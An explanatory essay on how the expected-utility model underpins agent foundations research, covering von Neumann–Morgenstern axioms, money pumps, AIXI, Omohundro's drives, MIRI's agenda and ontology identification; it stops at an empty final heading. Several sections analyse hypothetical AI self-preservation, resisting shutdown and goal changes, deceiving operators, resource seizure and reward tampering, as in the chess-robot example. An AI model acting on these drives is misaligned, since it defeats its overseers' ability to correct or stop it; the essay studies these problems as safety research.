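# The expected-utility model of advanced AI in agent foundations research: what rests on it and what holds without it

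## Expected utility and what it means to model an AI by it

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Its researchers study idealized agents mathematically, hoping to develop the right concepts before the AI systems that require them exist. Much of their work starts from one model, the expected-utility maximizer. This agent gives every possible outcome a fixed numerical score (its utility), weighs each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest weighted average. The premise is that this model will describe sufficiently advanced AI systems well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which argues against this premise, describes it as the traditional assumption of alignment researchers. The paper adds that many of them came to treat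 the problem of aligning AI as that of aligning an expected-utility maximizer.

Three topics in agent foundations developed around this premise. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist correction by its developers, including shutdown and changes to its goals. An agent is reflectively stable if, when able to rewrite itself, it would choose to keep its current goals and way of making decisions. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to a model of the world that it has since replaced. For each topic, the question is which part of the premise the known results depend on, and how much of those results still holds for a system that maximizes expected utility only approximately or only within one task.

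### One gamble in numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because it yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an expected-utility maximizer takes the umbrella.

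The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, writes the general rule for an act *a* as

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) · U(*s*ₐ)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*. Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence in *s*, its degree of belief expressed as a probability. U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state.

Now suppose the walker's utilities are 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The outcomes are ranked the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Deciding under uncertainty therefore requires knowing the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes.

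Utility is also not the same as money. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this in 1738 with a lottery ticket that had an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. It can be sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket, but not for a pauper, even though the expected payout is 10,000 ducats for both.

### The four axioms and the representation theorem

It's not obvious what would make one set of utilities the right one for an agent. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from the agent's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a probability. They required those preferences to meet four conditions.

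Completeness holds when, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference differs from having no ranking, because a small bonus added to one option breaks a tie but may not produce a preference between options the agent hasn't ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two outcomes that it seems reasonable to leave unranked: two more people in the world learning to read, and two more people living to sixty.

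An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C.

Continuity requires that if an agent ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. This rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. Many people think death is such an outcome and say they would accept no risk of it for $10. The usual reply is that the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

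Independence is the condition that the parts two lotteries share make no difference to which one the agent prefers. If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place. Of the four conditions, this is the one people most famously break, in a problem that Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. One ticket is drawn from a hundred, and people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many take the certain sum. When tickets 35 to 100 are changed to pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the lottery with the $2,500 prize. The change is the same for both options, so under independence nobody should switch. No utility function fits both choices, at least if the outcomes consist only of dollars.

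The theorem connects these conditions to the expected-utility calculation in the umbrella example. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The proof for a finite number of outcomes starts by assigning the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. By continuity, every outcome in between is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that gamble is the outcome's utility. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble. This turns the lottery into a compound gamble between the best and the worst, in which the overall chance of the best equals the original lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers the lottery with the larger overall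 chance of the best outcome.

The utility function is unique except for its scale and starting point. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. On a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, it has a utility of 4. Multiplying each utility on the first scale by 4 and adding 1 gives the utility on the second, much like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the traveller's choices stay the same.

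Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result has two limits that matter for its use in AI research. First, it takes probabilities as given. Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences in 1954, but he needed more axioms. Second, the axioms in both results constrain only the structure of preferences, so a system that cares only about winning chess games can satisfy them as well as one that cares about human welfare.

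### A money pump for cyclic preferences

A common argument for such axioms is that an agent that violates them will lose things it values. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and pays a unit to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. It now has A again but is 3 units poorer, and nothing in its preferences prevents it from repeating the trades. Decision theorists call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of a university dean who uses one on a job candidate, with three contracts and a bribe of $20 per exchange.

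The simple pump works only on an agent that treats every offer as the last. An agent that knows the whole sequence can reason backwards. It foresees that once it holds B, it will pay to return to A, so swapping C for B would eventually leave it with A minus the payments. It prefers to keep C, so it stops after the first swap.

Gustafsson's repair puts the payment first. The agent holds A and knows in advance what it will be offered. It can pay one unit now to keep A, which ends the trading. If it refuses, it can exchange A for B, and if it refuses that too, it can exchange A for C. At the last offer it would take C, since it prefers C to A. At the middle offer it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and it would take B, which it prefers. So refusing to pay means ending up with B, and the agent pays as long as it still prefers A minus one unit to B. Because it foresees its later choices,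 it pays to keep A, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson constructs arguments of this type for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he shows only that an agent who violates it will pay a fixed price, such as a penny, to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which seems odd but doesn't guarantee a loss. Other philosophers dispute the argument for completeness, and one family of proposals for safely shutting down AI systems depends on those philosophers being right.

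### Three readings of the premise

"The AI is an expected-utility maximizer" can be a literal claim about the AI's code, which anyone who can inspect the program can check. It means that the program represents probabilities and utilities explicitly, computes the expected utility of each available action, and chooses the action with the highest. A backgammon program that estimates its chance of winning after each legal move, and plays the move with the highest estimate, fits this description within backgammon.

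On the as-if reading, the claim is only about behaviour: the system chooses as some expected-utility maximizer would, however it arrives at its choices. Bales works with this weaker claim because the difference doesn't matter for predicting a system. This weaker claim is also the most that the representation theorem can support. An agent that fits the expected-utility model also fits rival models, in which its degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it fails to maximize expected utility. So a proof that an AI satisfied the axioms would show that a utility function represents its preferences, but it would take a further argument to show that the AI has that utility function or works that way internally.

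The third meaning is that AI systems approach the ideal of maximizing expected utility as they improve, even if no existing system maximizes anything. Katja Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes a pressure towards coherence, which is the degree to which a system's choices fit a single utility function and a single set of probabilities. The pressure has an effect only if the system, or someone with power over it, detects the inconsistency, has reason to care about the likely loss, and can change the preferences. Grace leaves open the possibility that the pressure is often too weak to matter, and whether competence forces coherence at all has been disputed since 2018.

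The ideal reading gives agent foundations its best claim to relevance, because researchers could then learn about imperfect maximizers in advance from theorems about perfect ones. It also leaves the most to prove. A system can move towards the ideal and still be far from having the properties proved of it, and how close the system must come will differ from one theorem to the next.

### Approximate and local maximization

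One way a system can fall short of the model is by maximizing only approximately, choosing options whose expected utility is within some margin of the best. A commuter who always takes a route within five minutes of the fastest is an approximate maximizer of time saved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that exact maximization is computationally intractable for many utility functions, which is a strong reason to expect no better than approximation from real machines. Bales replies that a tractable process might still come close, and the model would then describe it well, though imperfectly.

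Machine-learning researchers often use a looser notion, Boltzmann rationality, mostly to model human choice. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β ranges from zero (random choice) towards infinity (perfect maximization). With β = 1 and the first set of umbrella utilities, the walker takes the umbrella about 73% of the time and loses about 0.27 units on average compared with always taking it. Boltzmann rationality approximates maximization only on average, so a very bad option, which a strict margin would exclude, still has some chance of being chosen. For a safety result, that rare bad choice may be the one that matters.

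Local maximization means that an agent's choices fit one utility function within a task, domain or stretch of time, but not across them. For example, a woman might always pick the cheapest supplier at work, however long the search takes, and always pick whatever saves time on holiday, whatever it costs. She may be consistent in each setting, but no single exchange rate between money and time covers both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see most AI tools as coherent at best within the context of their use, and Bales considers that advanced systems might act as maximizers only in the situations they encounter most often, or only where someone is likely to exploit them.

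To maximize only locally, a system must have no overall score that ranks one context against another. Switching goals with the context isn't enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant whose reward depends on the user's current instruction and which tries to maximize its total reward over time. That total is a single utility function across all instructions, and it gives the assistant a reason to talk the user into easier ones.

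### Final outcomes and whole histories

Defining a utility function also requires specifying what it scores. An outcome-based function scores only the final state, while a history-based function scores the entire course of events, so two histories with the same ending can differ in value. History-based preferences are ordinary. A climber, for example, may care about reaching the summit on foot and think little of arriving by cable car, although the view is the same.

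But if utility can be assigned to whole histories, saying that an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility can be empty. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, a penny to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a penny to exchange the carrot for an apple. If utility depends only on the fruit and money the agent ends up with, this is a money pump. If utility also depends on time, the agent can prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. These preferences aren't cyclic, and each trade gave the agent what it wanted.

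Any behaviour can be described as maximizing expected utility. If we assign utility 1 to the exact sequence of actions that an agent performs and 0 to every other sequence, the agent is a perfect maximizer, even if all it does is lie still. Knowing only that an AI maximizes the expected value of some function over histories therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour.

The representation theorem doesn't determine which kind of utility function to use, because it holds for any finite set of outcomes, and an "outcome" may be a whole history. Any restriction has to come from elsewhere. Gustafsson proposes a rule of rationality that two outcomes count as the same if a rational agent must be indifferent between them. He argues that this removes the difference between "A, minus a payment" and "A, minus a payment, when one could have kept A for free". Bales, who wants to predict what AI will do, looks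 instead for evidence about the goals that advanced systems are likely to have, from current training methods or from a general tendency towards simple goals. Either restriction makes the model exclude some behaviour again, but it is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the four axioms.

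## How the model entered AI safety research, 2000–2015

### AIXI, an ideal that no computer can run

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define the most intelligent agent possible in his paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He started from the claim that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence amount to maximizing some utility function. But designers usually know neither the right utility function nor the environment in advance. Hutter therefore let the environment supply the utility, as a stream of numerical rewards, and gave the agent a way to learn about any environment that a computer program could simulate.

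The agent, AIXI, acts in cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ, then receives an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ, until its life ends with cycle *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole rule in one line:

*a*ₖ = argmax(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] · Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The parentheses after each argmax, max and Σ show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program *q* that would produce exactly these observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, so simpler environments count for more. The square brackets contain the total future reward. The maximizations and sums alternate because each later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then.

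Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and only two programs fit everything it has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program gets four times the weight of the longer one, so their shares are 80% and 20%. If the shorter program gives a reward of 1 only for pressing the left button, and the longer one only for pressing the right, then pressing left has an expected reward of 0.8, against 0.2 for right, so AIXI presses left. If more cycles remained, AIXI would also consider what it could learn from the press, since a program that predicts wrongly drops out of the sum.

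AIXI is literally an expected-utility maximizer, but it is uncomputable. Hutter's 2000 paper describes a version that runs every program up to a set length for a set time, so its computing time doubles with each bit added to the length limit. By 2012, researchers had built an approximation that learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error. Hutter had also proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, though he admitted that some of the known optimality results were weaker than he would like.

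Hutter presented AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to aim at, not as a prediction that they would reach it. The forum LessWrong, where much of the early discussion of agent foundations took place, likewise describes AIXI as a theoretical illustration, not a design. Hutter mostly listed questions about safety. He thought AIXI would probably improve itself and might threaten its teacher to get more reward, but he left open whether it could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in.

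### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) predicted in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* that self-improvement would push any AI towards the ideal of a rational economic agent, whether it began as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem prover.

Omohundro thought the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern were a poor basis for claiming that an advanced AI would maximize expected utility. It is hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history must obey a particular list of axioms, but easier to argue that it will waste resources if it disobeys them. He called anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards a vulnerability. In his version of the money pump, a driver with cyclic preferences among San Francisco, Berkeley and Palo Alto keeps driving from one to the next, wasting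 time and fuel. Another kind of vulnerability is a set of bets that the agent willingly accepts but that together lose money whatever happens. According to Omohundro's theorem, a system with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximizer.

Omohundro also needed to explain why machines would lose their vulnerabilities when people and animals keep theirs. His example of an animal's vulnerability was a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper for hours at a time, every day for a month. Evolution removes irrational behaviour only in situations that arise, and this bird's ancestors had never encountered a shiny bumper. A self-improving AI could inspect its design and remove vulnerabilities that nothing had exploited yet. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) adds that it would do so "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

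With that condition, the argument implies that a system will move towards the ideal but doesn't establish how close it will get. The driver's loop, like any simple money pump, also fails against an agent that plans ahead. Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system includes trying to accomplish a goal, so he argues only that goal-seeking systems will become consistent goal-seekers. His argument gives no reason to expect a system without goals to acquire them.

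Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made the same case for a general audience. His fullest account, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), appeared after the model had taken hold. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who rejects the argument, lays out its steps in *There are no coherence theorems*. The argument starts from supposed theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better. The next step is that sufficiently advanced agents won't pursue such strategies, so it should be possible to represent them as expected-utility maximizers. This version requires only that advanced agents avoid dominated strategies, whether or not they do so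 by modifying themselves.

### Why a chess robot would resist being switched off

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, asks what an expected-utility maximizer would do. He describes several "drives", tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. His main example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess.

Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins. It expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running and none if its operators switch it off, and it puts the chance that they will do so today at 10%. If it does nothing, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. Disabling the switch would cut the chance of shutdown to 1% but take up time worth 20 games. That gives 0.99 × 1,000 − 20 = 970, so the robot disables the switch, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving. In general, resistance pays whenever

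(*p* − *p*′) × (*V*on − *V*off) > *c*

Here *p* is the chance of shutdown if the agent does nothing and *p*′ the chance if it resists. *V*on and *V*off are its expected utilities when running and when off, and *c* is the disutility of resisting.

The agent has a reason to resist shutdown only if it can predict how shutdown affects its score, can change the odds of shutdown without losing too much score, and expects to score higher running than off. Each of these conditions can fail. The third would fail if the robot's utility counted games won by any machine and its operators planned to replace it with a stronger player. *V*off would then exceed *V*on, and the robot would have a reason to prefer shutdown.

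Goal preservation follows from a similar comparison. Suppose the operators want to reprogram the robot to count wins at checkers instead of chess. Call its present utility function U and the proposed one U′. The robot scores both futures with U, because U guides its choice now. Its future self will follow the plan with the highest expected U if it keeps U, and the plan with the highest expected U′ if it accepts U′. No plan has a higher expected U than the first, so keeping U is never worse by that standard, and it is better whenever the two plans differ in expected chess wins. A robot that would win 1,000 chess games if left alone, and none after reprogramming, will resist the change even if it would go on to win 10,000 games of checkers.

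This reasoning assumes that a utility function affects the world only through the plans it leads to. Omohundro gives three exceptions where this assumption fails. A utility function might refer to its own contents, for instance by rewarding time during which the stored function equals zero. Storing the function might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or an agent might adopt a preference for retaliating even when this harms its own interests, and reveal it to others so that they believe its threats. Omohundro considers the first case obscure, the second unlikely and the third more interesting.

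His argument about resources is simpler. The agent has a reason to acquire more space, time, matter and energy because they make almost any goal easier to reach. In the 2007 talk, the chess machine ends up wanting to build a spaceship because most of the resources are in space.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined these claims into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals because those are useful for almost anything. Yudkowsky concluded, as LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarizes, that most AIs would be extremely dangerous merely by being indifferent to one or more human values, since people and their surroundings contain matter and energy that an AI could use for something else. At this stage, the argument that the thesis applies to almost any goal was based on examples, and formal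 theorems on power-seeking came later.

Expected-utility maximization alone also doesn't imply that the robot would resist being switched off. A utility function over whole histories could give a low score to any history in which the robot interferes with its off switch, and a robot that maximized this function would leave the switch alone. The robot would resist if the function scored only outcomes, such as games won. Omohundro recognized that the choice of what to score matters. A robot has a reason to raise its internal win counter without playing if it maximizes the number in the counter, but not if it maximizes actual wins.

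### The research agenda of 2014

MIRI built a research programme on these arguments. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) cite Omohundro's paper for the claim that more resources help with nearly all goals. They conclude that most goals would give a superintelligent agent reasons to deceive its operators and resist changes to its design. Their report, which appeared as a book chapter in 2017, sets out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent helps its programmers improve its design, since early versions will contain mistakes.

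They chose problems that researchers could work on immediately, that few others were studying, and that mattered for alignment in particular. The problems also had to be ones that nobody could safely leave to AI systems, because an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to remove that reason.

Soares and Fallenstein defend the use of idealized models with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a machine's calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal method, which lists every possible continuation of the game as a branching tree, marks each finished game as a win, loss or draw, and works backwards to find the best move. No computer can build the full tree, but without the ideal method it would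 be hard to explain why a practical shortcut should play well. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similarly precise statement of the problem of general intelligence, which would later help to show why a practical system solves it.

The chess analogy supports working on ideals before the machines exist, but it doesn't show that expected utility is the right ideal. No rules define success for agents in general the way the rules of chess define winning, and it is disputed whether the best agents would maximize expected utility.

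Some of the case for theoretical research holds without the expected-utility model. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Instead, the algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm had no beliefs about the future and no plan, but it found a solution that its designers' simplified model of the task would have excluded.

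### What each problem takes from expected utility

The agenda names fourteen technical problems and one philosophical one. Expected utility serves as a prediction of how real systems will behave in some of these problems, and as a simplification that makes the problem easier to state in others. It hardly matters to several of them.

| Problem | Question | Role of expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | How should an agent learn about a world that contains it? | Hardly any |
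| Ontology identification | How can an agent find what its goal refers to in a new model of the world? | Simplification: assumes a goal that scores states of the world |
| Theory of counterfactuals | What would happen if the agent acted otherwise? | Simplification: supplies the usual meaning of "best action" |
| Logical counterfactuals | What would follow if an algorithm gave a different output? | Hardly any |
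| Impossible possibilities | How can a limited reasoner assign probabilities to logical claims? | Hardly any |
| Logical priors | Which probabilities should it start from? | Hardly any |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent assess a successor smarter than itself? | Simplification: the agent judges successors by a fixed goal |
| Löbian obstacle | How can it trust a successor that reasons as it does? | Hardly any: the difficulty lies in formal logic |
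| Corrigibility | How can an agent reason as if its own design may be flawed? | Prediction: agents resist correction by default |
| Utility indifference | Can an agent switch goals on demand without trying to cause or prevent the switch? | Prediction, and also the form of the solution |
| Domesticity | How can an agent have a reason to keep its impact low? | Prediction: a strong optimizer will find loopholes |
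| Multi-level world-models | How can a system build models at several levels of detail from sense data? | Hardly any |
| Ambiguity identification | What do the training examples leave open? | Hardly any |
| Operator modeling | How can a system infer what its operators want? | Simplification, applied to the humans |
| Normative uncertainty | What should one do when unsure what is right? | Hardly any |

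In decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein take expected utility as given. An agent could go through its possible actions and choose the one with the most expected utility, but a deterministic program will take only one action, and it isn't clear what "would happen" if it took another. They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent holds its copy's choice fixed, defecting always gets it 1 more. But the copy will do whatever the agent does, so the agent gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. Both calculations maximize the same utility and differ only in whether they hold the copy's choice fixed.

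Work on logical uncertainty depends even less on utility. A reasoner may know the position of every lever in a machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes, and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will reach. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Any system with limited computing time faces the same difficulty, even if it maximizes nothing. The expected-utility model makes the same assumption because it uses standard probability theory, so this research would correct the model as well as use it.

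AIXI has a similar place in the agenda, as a useful model with known faults. AIXI is separate from its environment and affects it only through its outputs, whereas a real machine is part of the world and runs on hardware that the world can alter. AIXI also maximizes the rewards it receives, and Soares and Fallenstein expect agents of this type to seize control of their own inputs and neglect whatever the rewards were meant to measure.

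The expected-utility premise matters most for the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that lead an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to prevent others from pressing it. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares, 2015), a short summary for the Future of Life Institute, attributes the difficulty to "default incentives for rational agents", the same incentives that Omohundro's chess robot has. If capable systems turn out not to maximize utility over outcomes, logical uncertainty remains as hard as before, but the shutdown problem needs a new argument for why the agent would resist. Later theorems state exactly how the shutdown problem depends on the premise.

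### What the agenda's authors conceded

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged the gap between their models and practical machines. They argued that a general theory of reliable decision-making would help people design and evaluate practical methods, even though it might be too idealized to implement directly. They said it was unclear whether anyone could fully solve the problems. Work on corrigibility was confined to toy examples, and the models of self-improvement relied on formal logic, although practical agents would have to reason under uncertainty. They also accepted that people might build superintelligence from poorly understood methods without any of this theory. Starting early meant their research might prove irrelevant, but they considered not preparing at all a larger risk.

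In 2017, Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIXI is very close to the kind of theory MIRI was looking for, yet didn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. How damaging this objection is depends on what the theory is for. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four answers. The research might (1) produce useful by-products, (2) reduce confusion about what agents are, (3) yield a theory precise enough to build a safe agent from the ground up, or (4) yield one precise enough to predict roughly what any agent will do. They found several people at MIRI who defended the second answer, at least one who thought the third was possible, and none who defended the fourth, although John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, did.

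MIRI's researchers could accept that real systems might look nothing like their models and still defend most of the agenda. That defence is weaker for corrigibility, because they expected agents to resist shutdown on the basis of a prediction about how advanced agents would behave.

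## Goals when the agent's picture of the world changes, from 2011

An agent that scores states of the world needs a list of possible states, and it may have to replace that list as it learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), by Peter de Blanc of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), describes what can then go wrong. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep some region at a set temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility function is a formula about atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms aren't fundamental and may not appear in its model at all.

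An ontology is the set of states and objects that a model contains. In de Blanc's notation, the utility function U: O₀ → ℝ assigns a real number to each state of the old ontology O₀. It isn't defined for states of the new ontology O₁, so it gives them no score, not even a low one. An agent can protect its utility function from every rewrite and still face an ontological crisis, because its new model no longer contains the states that the function scores.

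AIXI avoids the problem because it receives rewards through a channel that stays the same whatever it learns. De Blanc rejects this solution because he wants the goal to refer to the world itself, not to a signal the agent could tamper with.

### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action *x*, and the world moves from its previous state to a new one with probabilities given by a table *T*ˣ. The agent then receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state, and a table *A* gives the probability of each reading in each state.

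De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average utility of the old states *t* that it maps to:

U₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) · U₀(*t*)

To choose φ, he pairs it with a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse, and checks how well each model can substitute for the other. The agent can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating its current state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The best pair of maps makes such detours as accurate as possible, which means minimizing

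Σₓ D(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + D(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ D(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of each pair of tables. It is zero when the tables agree and grows as the translated predictions get worse. (The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's text, because his displayed formula multiplies tables whose sizes don't match.)

He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth square has a utility of 1 and the others 0. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small improvements, which led it to several different stopping points. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

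| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the old corridor maps to the same end of the new one, and the new middle square is about half old square 2 and half old square 3. The fifth square therefore gets a utility of 1 and the rest get 0, so the agent walks to the right end, as de Blanc thinks it should.

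The right end is an easy goal because the agent can see when it has arrived. If the goal had been the old third square, the same φ would give the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the new third square 0.496, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is correct if the programmer meant "one step from the right end", but not if she meant "third from the left". Both descriptions fitted the same square in the short corridor, and neither model contains information about which one she meant.

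The translation also loses information. A step left from the new middle square always leads to square 2. When the step is taken through the old model, using the maps de Blanc found, it leads to square 2 with a probability of only about 35% and to square 1 with a probability of about 51%. He says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original, but the middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

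A more serious failure arises because the criterion compares only how states change and what the sensors show. Suppose a vault contains either gold or a perfect fake, and the agent could never find out which through any action or sensor reading. A map that swaps the two meets the criterion as well as one that matches gold with gold, so an agent that started out valuing gold could end up valuing the fake. The criterion therefore can't reliably preserve goals that reach beyond the agent's sensors, which are the kind De Blanc wanted. He called the method "ad-hoc" and impractical for large models, and hoped it would prompt others to find something better.

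### Looking for diamond in a model of quantum physics

Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda included this problem as ontology identification, which means finding what a goal refers to in a new model. De Blanc's new model at least came with a list of states, but AIXI's models are arbitrary computer programs, and a program can predict observations well without having a part labelled "atom".

Soares and Fallenstein use the example of an agent meant to produce as much diamond as possible. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the alignment website Arbital, measures diamond by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, so a lack of it can't explain any failure. Its programmers can interpret a program's predictions about the agent's webcam because they know the format of webcam data, but they have no general way to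 identify what represents carbon in the rest of the program. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would only give it a reason to put pictures in front of the camera.

The programmers might instead let the agent consider only universes made of classical atoms, in which carbon has a fixed label that the utility function can count. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe surrounding that computer, and it's unclear what this would lead it to do in ours.

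A chemist would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Nobody has a general rule for such decisions, and some of them require a judgement about what is valuable. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't settle whether it counts as carbon. The agent could ask its programmers, as long as it can still identify them in its new model. The problem could also arise without new physics, when the agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

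### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) considers two agents with different models rather than one agent whose model changes. A person's values refer to things in that person's model of the world, and an AI with a different model has to serve them. Wentworth represents the person as an expected-utility maximizer with a causal model. Most variables in that model, such as a stranger's happiness or a tree, are latent, meaning that the person infers them but never observes them directly. The person's utility depends on the true values of these variables, not on the person's estimates, because people want strangers to be happy and not just to look happy.

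A latent variable may have no true value. For example, someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, but an accurate model contains no ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model may predict badly, but the variables the person cares about may not exist in the AI's own model.

Asking people what they value doesn't avoid this problem. If they rank pictures of possible worlds, they will put those where the news reports mass graves near the bottom, and the AI may conclude that killings should go unreported. If they rank the AI's actions instead, they have to foresee the consequences, and a premodern person asked about genetic engineering wouldn't have the concepts to do that. Observing people's choices leaves gaps too, because those choices don't reveal how much they value the happiness of people they will never affect.

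Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, replied that a general rule for matching models shouldn't settle these cases. People already have ways of revising what they care about when something turns out not to exist, and Demski wants the AI to learn the ones they would endorse. He also wants the AI to use the person's prior beliefs along with their utility function. Otherwise it could make plans based on a belief the person distrusts, such as that the moon is made of blue cheese.

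### What the problem assumes

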